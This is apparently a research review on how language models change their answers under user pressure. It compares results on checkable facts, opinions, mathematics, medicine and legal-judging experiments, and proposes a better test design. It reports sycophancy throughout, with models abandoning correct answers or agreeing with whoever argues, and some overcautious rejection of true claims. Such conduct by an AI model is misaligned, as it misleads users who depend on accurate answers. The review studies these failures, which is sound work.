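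The experiment used 1,919 facts from CounterFact, a dataset that pairs each true fact with a false alternative. Each model wrote a message arguing for the false version, then read the message and answered the question. The table shows the follow rate, the percentage of all questions on which the model gave the false answer. These results are for messages written without instructions to use a particular persuasive technique.

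| Model | People | Geography | Culture | Everyday life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.5 | 14.7 | 17.6 | 11.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1 | 22.5 | 30.7 | 11.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 47.5 | 39.6 | 48.4 | 31.1 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 63.6 | 76.1 | 70.2 | 61.6 |

GPT-4o accepted false claims about people most often. With 844 questions about people and 516 about geography, the nine-point gap between the two is very unlikely to be due to chance. Ju and colleagues also told the models to use one of 11 techniques, such as flattery, repetition or an appeal to authority. False claims about people still succeeded more often than those about geography with all 11 techniques, and more often than those about culture with ten.

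Obscurity is a likely reason. Roth is far less famous than Munich, and a wrong city for a minor writer is easy to believe. The claims were also harmless, since a job in Paris damages nobody's reputation. If OpenAI has trained GPT-4o to be careful about real people, that training presumably focused on accusations and private matters. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether GPT-4o would resist a false accusation.

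### Knowledge or trained caution

A model can reject a false accusation because it knows the facts, or because it has learned to reject accusations. These two reasons are easy to confuse if the experimenters use only false accusations, since both lead to the right answer.

True claims that sound false would show whether a model rejects myths out of knowledge or caution. The CIA gave people LSD without telling them in the 1950s, and a model that relies on knowledge should accept this while rejecting the Roswell story. A model that relies on caution would tend to reject both. GPT-3 rejected some true conspiracies when asked for a scientific judgement, and GPT-4o turned down most valid corrections on DuET-PD's safety questions. Both results look more like caution.

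Refusing to answer is a cruder form of caution. In NewsGuard's audits, refusals disappeared between August 2024 and August 2025, while false answers rose by 17 percentage points and corrections by 14. This suggests that the chatbots could have corrected the false claim in roughly half the cases where they had refused to answer, and would have repeated it in the rest. The estimate is rough because the claims and the chatbots also changed between the audits.

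If a model rejects claims out of caution rather than knowledge, its answers should also depend on whether a claim is insulting. GPT-3 rejected most negative stereotypes but agreed that Asians are hardworking. Chang and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for leaders. When they asked DeepSeek to rate Xi, the reasoning it wrote before its answer described the topic as highly sensitive and included something close to an instruction to avoid commenting on his domestic policies. This is good evidence of caution about Xi, but it concerns ratings rather than the false claims.

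Chang and colleagues also invented three world leaders to check whether the models would claim knowledge they didn't have, and both models recognized almost every time that these people weren't real. A better test could use the same names, with a user arguing equally hard that a leader won a medal for bravery and that she embezzled public money. Because a model has no facts about an invented leader, any extra resistance to the second claim must come from caution or from a general sense of what is likely. Asking the model beforehand how common each thing is among real leaders would help separate the two explanations.

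The most direct test would compare a model before and after its developers trained it as an assistant, which is possible for open models released in both versions. Du and colleagues' method would suit this test because they used it on models without assistant training. If the model already resisted a text claiming that Hitler died in Argentina before that training, its resistance would have to come from the text it first learned from. If it resisted only afterward, the resistance would come from the assistant training, and further training for warmth might well undo it.

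## Checkable answers and questions open to interpretation

Whether a president embezzled public money has a correct answer, even if nobody has found the records yet. Informed people could read every record and still disagree about whether she governed well. A model that a user talks out of a correct answer about the money has made an error, but if the user lowers its assessment of her government, whether that is a fault depends on how much weight the user's arguments deserved.

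A checkable claim has an agreed answer that someone can establish by calculation, records or observation. A stance change is a shift on a question with no agreed answer, so researchers can't score it as an error. A model that never changed its stance would ignore good arguments as well as bad ones.

A question's topic doesn't show whether it has a checkable answer. Khatun and Brown's "controversies" included 57 statements with a known answer. The hateful posts in LatentHatred come with an answer key, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a confident answer there reflects a strong initial stance rather than an objective truth. High robustness on those posts therefore shows only that a model kept its view, which may be wrong.

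### How researchers score errors and stance changes

Scoring is fairly simple when there is an answer key. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) used 1.2 million trials built around medical questions with verified answers and physician-reviewed false claims. When the model answered before seeing the false claim, the study counted only reversals of correct answers, as Farm did. When the claim was part of the opening question, the study counted a reply as sycophantic only if it was wrong and agreed with the user's claim.

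When a question has no answer key, researchers can measure how far the model's stated agreement shifts, or they can look for contradictions. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses 1,591 pairs of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Each pair describes the same dispute from both sides. A model that tells both narrators they were in the right has contradicted itself, and researchers can detect this without deciding who was right.

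A single persuadability score for both kinds of question doesn't show which kind a model changes its answers on. Suppose model A changes its stance in 40% of arguments about politics but never gives up a correct answer to a factual question, while model B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each, both score 20%. If three-quarters of the questions are political, A scores 30% and B scores 10%, so B looks more resistant even though it is the one that gives up correct answers.

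### Opinions and sums in models from 2023

Ranaldi and Pucci (2023), in *When Large Language Models contradict humans?*, made an early comparison of opinions with mathematics. In the opinion prompts, a user briefly describes themselves, states a belief and asks for the model's view. In one version, GPT-4o judged whether the model's view matched the user's. The table shows the percentage of matches for five of the seven models.

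| Model | Philosophy | Language-processing research | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 93.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 88.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 83.5 | 81.0 | 84.3 |
| Mixtral | 71.7 | 66.5 | 63.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.2 | 60.8 | 64.6 |

The users in these prompts took opposing positions on the same topics, so a model with a fixed view could not have agreed with all of them. Such a model would have agreed roughly half the time if the two sides were about equally common. GPT-4 can't have had a political view that 93% of the users shared. The figures still don't measure persuasion, because nobody asked the models for their views beforehand.

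Ranaldi and Pucci tested models on two sets of math word problems. The user proposed an answer and asked whether the model agreed. The wrong answers were off by one. Ranaldi and Pucci write in their abstract that models don't follow users' hints on questions with an objective answer, but in their results section they report high rates of agreement with the wrong numbers on both sets.

Two follow-up tests help explain this. When the experimenters made the wrong numbers wildly inaccurate, the models disagreed with the user. When they kept only problems the model had solved unaided, agreement with wrong hints fell sharply. Much of the original agreement therefore came from problems the models couldn't do, which also distort follow rates. The contrast between opinions and mathematics holds when a model can do the sum or easily spot the error, but it is weak for small errors in hard problems.

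Outside mathematics, too, models accepted false claims more often when the claims were close to the truth. Ranaldi and Pucci asked models to summarize a celebrity's biography but attributed it to someone else. GPT-4 accepted the wrong name in 2.7% of cases when it was a poet's and in 36.2% when it was another celebrity's, although the prompt included the biography.

Some models accepted false claims from users even when they were able to check the answer. In *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023), all but the smallest model rejected nearly all the false addition statements they were shown, but when the user endorsed a false statement, all the models tended to switch and agree. GPT-5's results on PARROT's elementary mathematics questions show that later models do better, at least under light pressure.

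### Subjective claims and misinformation

*Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025) tested 961 subjective claims, such as that shops should be allowed to sell lab-grown meat, and 817 false answers from TruthfulQA, using the same format and scale for both. One model argued for a claim while another replied and rated its agreement from 1 (completely oppose) to 5 (completely support). The longer conversations allowed four persuasive messages.

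The score is the change in agreement as a share of the largest change possible in that direction:

$$\text{change} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{5 - \text{initial}} & \text{if agreement rises} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{initial} - 1} & \text{if agreement falls} \end{cases}$$

A model that moves from 2 to 4 gets the same score, 2/3, on a claim about lab-grown meat as on the false claim that Canada is part of the UK. The model's susceptibility is the average of such scores.

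GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini resisted false claims much better than the other models. Bozdag and colleagues put GPT-4o's advantage over Llama 3.3 70B at more than 50%. On subjective claims, both GPT models were more flexible, and in the longer conversations GPT-4o moved more than GPT-4o-mini. Claude 3 Haiku moved the most. A model's rank on opinions is therefore a poor guide to its rank on facts, which is a strong reason to report the two separately.

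The score is harder to interpret for false claims than for opinions. If a model's agreement with a false claim rises from 4 to 5, it gets the maximum score of 1, although it never gave up a correct answer. If its agreement rises from 1 to 2, it scores 0.25 while still rejecting the claim. The experiment used all 817 questions, not only those the model answered correctly, so the score mixes errors the model already had with errors it was persuaded to make.

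Bozdag and colleagues also gave models a multiple-choice question after the argument. In 64% to 78% of cases, depending on which one was tested, the models both reported agreement on the scale and chose the false answer the argument supported.

One of the false claims printed as an example looks mislabelled. In it, the persuader argues that veins appear blue because of how blue and red light penetrate human tissue, which is close to the standard explanation. The popular myth is that blood without oxygen is blue. If the experiment used the claim in that form, a model that accepted this roughly correct explanation would have been counted as misinformed.

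Opinions are difficult in a different way, because the model's starting point is uncertain. Bozdag and colleagues asked five models to rate their agreement with the subjective claims five more times. GPT-4o's repeated ratings barely varied, but its initial rating in the experiment matched the most common of them only 66% of the time and differed from their average by 0.38 points. Llama 3.1 8B's initial rating matched 16% of the time. Bozdag and colleagues conclude that most of the models hold consistent opinions. But the mismatch suggests that the context of the question changed the rating before anyone had argued, so small shifts on subjective claims may not be due to persuasion.

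For false claims, the agreement scores also dropped at the final question, which reminded the model of the claim. Bozdag and colleagues explain that a strong persuadee sometimes convinced a weak persuader to change its position, then reported agreement with that new position instead of the original falsehood. This could happen with opinions too, but then nobody can say which position was mistaken.

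The comparison can't show that checkability causes the difference. The subjective claims concern politics, ethics and social questions, while the false ones are mostly well-known misconceptions that are often refuted in training data. A language model might also start closer to the middle of the scale on a policy question, and the odds model predicts that its answer would then shift more easily.

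### Mathematics and medicine

*SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) put mathematical and medical questions with right answers to ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, then disputed the models' answers. It reported sycophantic behaviour in 58.19% of cases, a figure cited by Huang and colleagues, among others. That figure counts every change of answer, including corrections. The table separates corrections from other changes, as percentages of all responses, based on the paper's counts.

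| | Mathematics | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Any change of answer | 59.1 | 56.8 |
| Right to wrong | 5.8 | 27.5 |
| Wrong to right | 53.3 | 29.3 |

Models changed from a right answer to a wrong one nearly five times as often in medicine as in mathematics. They changed their answers slightly more often overall in mathematics, but nine in ten of those changes were corrections, compared with about half in medicine.

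These figures are shares of all responses, whereas a misinformed rate is a share of the responses that began right, but we can still calculate a minimum for that rate. In mathematics, 53.3% of responses changed from wrong to right, so at most 46.7% began right. The 5.8% that changed from right to wrong therefore make up at least 12% of those that began right. The same calculation for medicine gives at least 39%. Mathematics could reach 39% only if no more than 15% of its responses began right, so the gap is probably real, although it may be smaller than the raw figures suggest.

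An obvious explanation is that a model can recalculate a disputed sum but cannot check a drug's effects that way. The difference may also come from scoring. A mathematical answer is usually short and either right or wrong, while a medical answer may be a paragraph that is partly right, and a grader might mark it correct at first but incorrect after the model changes its emphasis under pressure.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* repeats the procedure with 500 mathematical and 500 medical questions and evaluates only changes from right to wrong answers. This avoids treating corrections as sycophancy, but it doesn't measure whether a model accepts corrections, which Tan and colleagues tested separately.

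### When a judge is supposed to be persuadable

Judges are expected to be open to argument. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested models as judges in 15 real appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one appeal judge had dissented in each case, which they took as a sign that competent experts could disagree about it.

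Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote 1,200 arguments for the two sides. Each of 20 judges, some of them the same model with different amounts of reasoning, then received the facts and one argument per side, always from different advocates. The advocates appeared on either side at random, so a judge that ignored them would let each win half the time. For two advocates who win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* contests, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

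$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

If one advocate wins 75% of the contests, *p* is 0.25. If it wins all of them, *p* is 0.5.

Every judge was persuadable to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, *p* ranged from 0.08 to 0.20, so the better advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time. GPT-5.1, the strongest advocate, beat GPT-4o, the weakest, between 63% and just over 90% of the time, depending on the judge.

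A low score can mean that a judge has a view of its own, or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average scores, but when Suttle and Lillis swapped the order of the parties and their arguments, its verdict changed in 58% of cases, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The order has no legal significance, so a verdict that depends on it is defective. Researchers can therefore identify some bad stance changes even when nobody can say which party should have won.

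The same arguments also had very different effects when the judge saw only one side. Suttle and Lillis asked each judge to decide the case without arguments, then gave it one of GPT-5.1's arguments for the opposite verdict. In one version the judge saw the argument in a fresh conversation, and in the other it saw its own earlier verdict followed by a user message making the argument.

| Judge | Changed verdict, fresh conversation (%) | Changed verdict, after its own earlier verdict (%) |
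|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning | 19 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger reasoning budget | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, larger reasoning budget | 11 | 55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, no reasoning | 29 | 88 |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 82 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet gave way five times as often when a user contradicted it as when it read the argument on its own. Both versions used the same bank of arguments, so the arguments' legal content can't explain the difference. Suttle and Lillis attribute it to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 became firmer once it had committed to a position, which also has nothing to do with the merits of the case.

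The judges responded to more than rhetoric. In another test, an advocate that had seen a summary of the arguments from the real case competed against the same model without the summary. The better-informed version won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge, with win rates from 51% to 68%. Two law graduates who compared arguments in pairs both ranked GPT-5.1's highest overall, as the judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o's last. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than chance, so human opinion is an unreliable standard for which argument ought to persuade.

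Models were less persuadable on the Irish cases than on the American ones in 34 of 40 set-ups. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the larger reasoning budget, *p* was 0.07 for the Irish cases and 0.20 for the American ones. The odds model would predict the opposite, because models have probably read far more American than Irish law and so should hold firmer views on the American cases. Suttle and Lillis suggest that judges who know the law better can tell strong legal arguments from weak ones. But the difference between countries was statistically significant in only 13 of the 40 set-ups, and with five cases per country, it could be due to the particular cases.

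### One war, three claims

A model under pressure to accept a claim may be unable to check it, even if the claim can be checked in principle. How much a model can check varies greatly between a sum, a date and a historical judgement, as three claims about the First World War show.

Suppose a user says that the First World War lasted 1,461 days up to 28 July 1918 and another 106 up to the armistice, making 1,577 in all. The correct total is 1,567. The model needs no knowledge of the war to find the error, because both numbers are in the conversation. It can add them again, add them in a different order, or subtract 106 from 1,577 and get 1,471 instead of 1,461. Each check gives evidence that doesn't depend on how confident the user sounds. A model that accepts 1,577 either didn't do the check or ignored the result.

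Suppose a user says that Britain declared war on Germany on 14 August 1914, when the date was 4 August. The model can't calculate the date, but it can compare the claim with related facts, such as that German troops entered Belgium on 4 August and that Britain's ultimatum over Belgium expired that night. However, those facts come from the same training, and the user can dispute them too. For a minor event, there may be no related facts. A web search would let the model check a record, if it finds a reliable one. Without a search, the model can only give the date it recalls and its confidence in that date, and it should not treat the user's insistence as a source.

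Suppose a user argues that Germany was mainly responsible for the First World War. Historians have disagreed about this for a century, so the model can't look up the answer, but it can check parts of the argument. For example, the claim that Russia ordered general mobilization only after Germany declared war on it is false, because Russia's order came two days earlier. The model can also check whether the argument deals with Austria-Hungary's decisions, and whether the same reasoning would also put the blame on another country. It might then reasonably move towards the user's view, keep its original position, or say that the evidence supports several readings. It would be unreasonable for it to agree with this user and then agree just as warmly with the next one, who blames Russia.

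A sum is easy to check only for a model that can add. For a model as weak as Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the small model in PARROT, a disputed total is no easier to check than a disputed date. A user might ask a strong model to prove that every continuous function on the interval between 0 and 1 is bounded. That is true if the interval includes its endpoints and false if it doesn't, because 1/*x* grows without limit near 0. The model will quickly find a counterexample if it looks for one, but if it simply does as asked, it may write a fluent proof that assumes the endpoints are included without saying so.

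Theorems at the edge of a model's ability are even harder to check, because the error may be in just one of several conditions, and finding it may take as much work as proving the corrected version. The statement has a definite answer, but the model is in much the same position as with an obscure date, except that more time or a stronger model may settle the question. Whether a claim is checkable therefore depends on the model, its tools and the effort it spends.

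### Holding the topic fixed

None of these studies holds the topic fixed and varies only whether a claim is checkable. Ranaldi and Pucci changed the subject, the format and the wording of the request together. Bozdag and colleagues kept the format but compared policy debates with popular misconceptions. Both of SycEval's subjects are checkable, and all the legal cases are contested. *Why LLMs Give In* keeps the medical question the same and, in some trials, puts the verified answer in the model's instructions. The model can then check a claim it might otherwise remember poorly. But the instructions also show the model which answer the developer prefers, so they add authority along with information.

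The three claims about the war suggest a better design. An experimenter could write many such sets, each with a sum, a date and a disputed judgement about the same event, and put all of them as yes/no questions. Because the judgements have no answer key, the score would have to work without one. In separate conversations, the same user could argue for the claim and against it:

$$\text{swing} = \text{share agreeing after arguments for} - \text{share agreeing after arguments against}$$

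If a model blames Germany in 80% of conversations after hearing the case for it and 30% after hearing the case against, its swing is 50 percentage points. When the question has a checkable answer, such as a sum or a date, any swing means that the model gave a wrong answer in some conversations, either because the user talked it into an error or failed to talk it out of one. When the question calls for judgement, some swing is reasonable. The experimenter could test how much by adding a version in which the user insists without giving evidence. If the model moves just as far in that version, it isn't responding to the evidence.

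Starting confidence would still differ, since a model is usually more confident about a sum than about who caused a war. To separate confidence from checkability, the experimenter could ask each question many times beforehand, then compare a date the model gets right eight times in ten with a judgement it also gives eight times in ten. If persuasion still shifted the judgement more than the date, the judgement's lack of an agreed answer would be a plausible reason.
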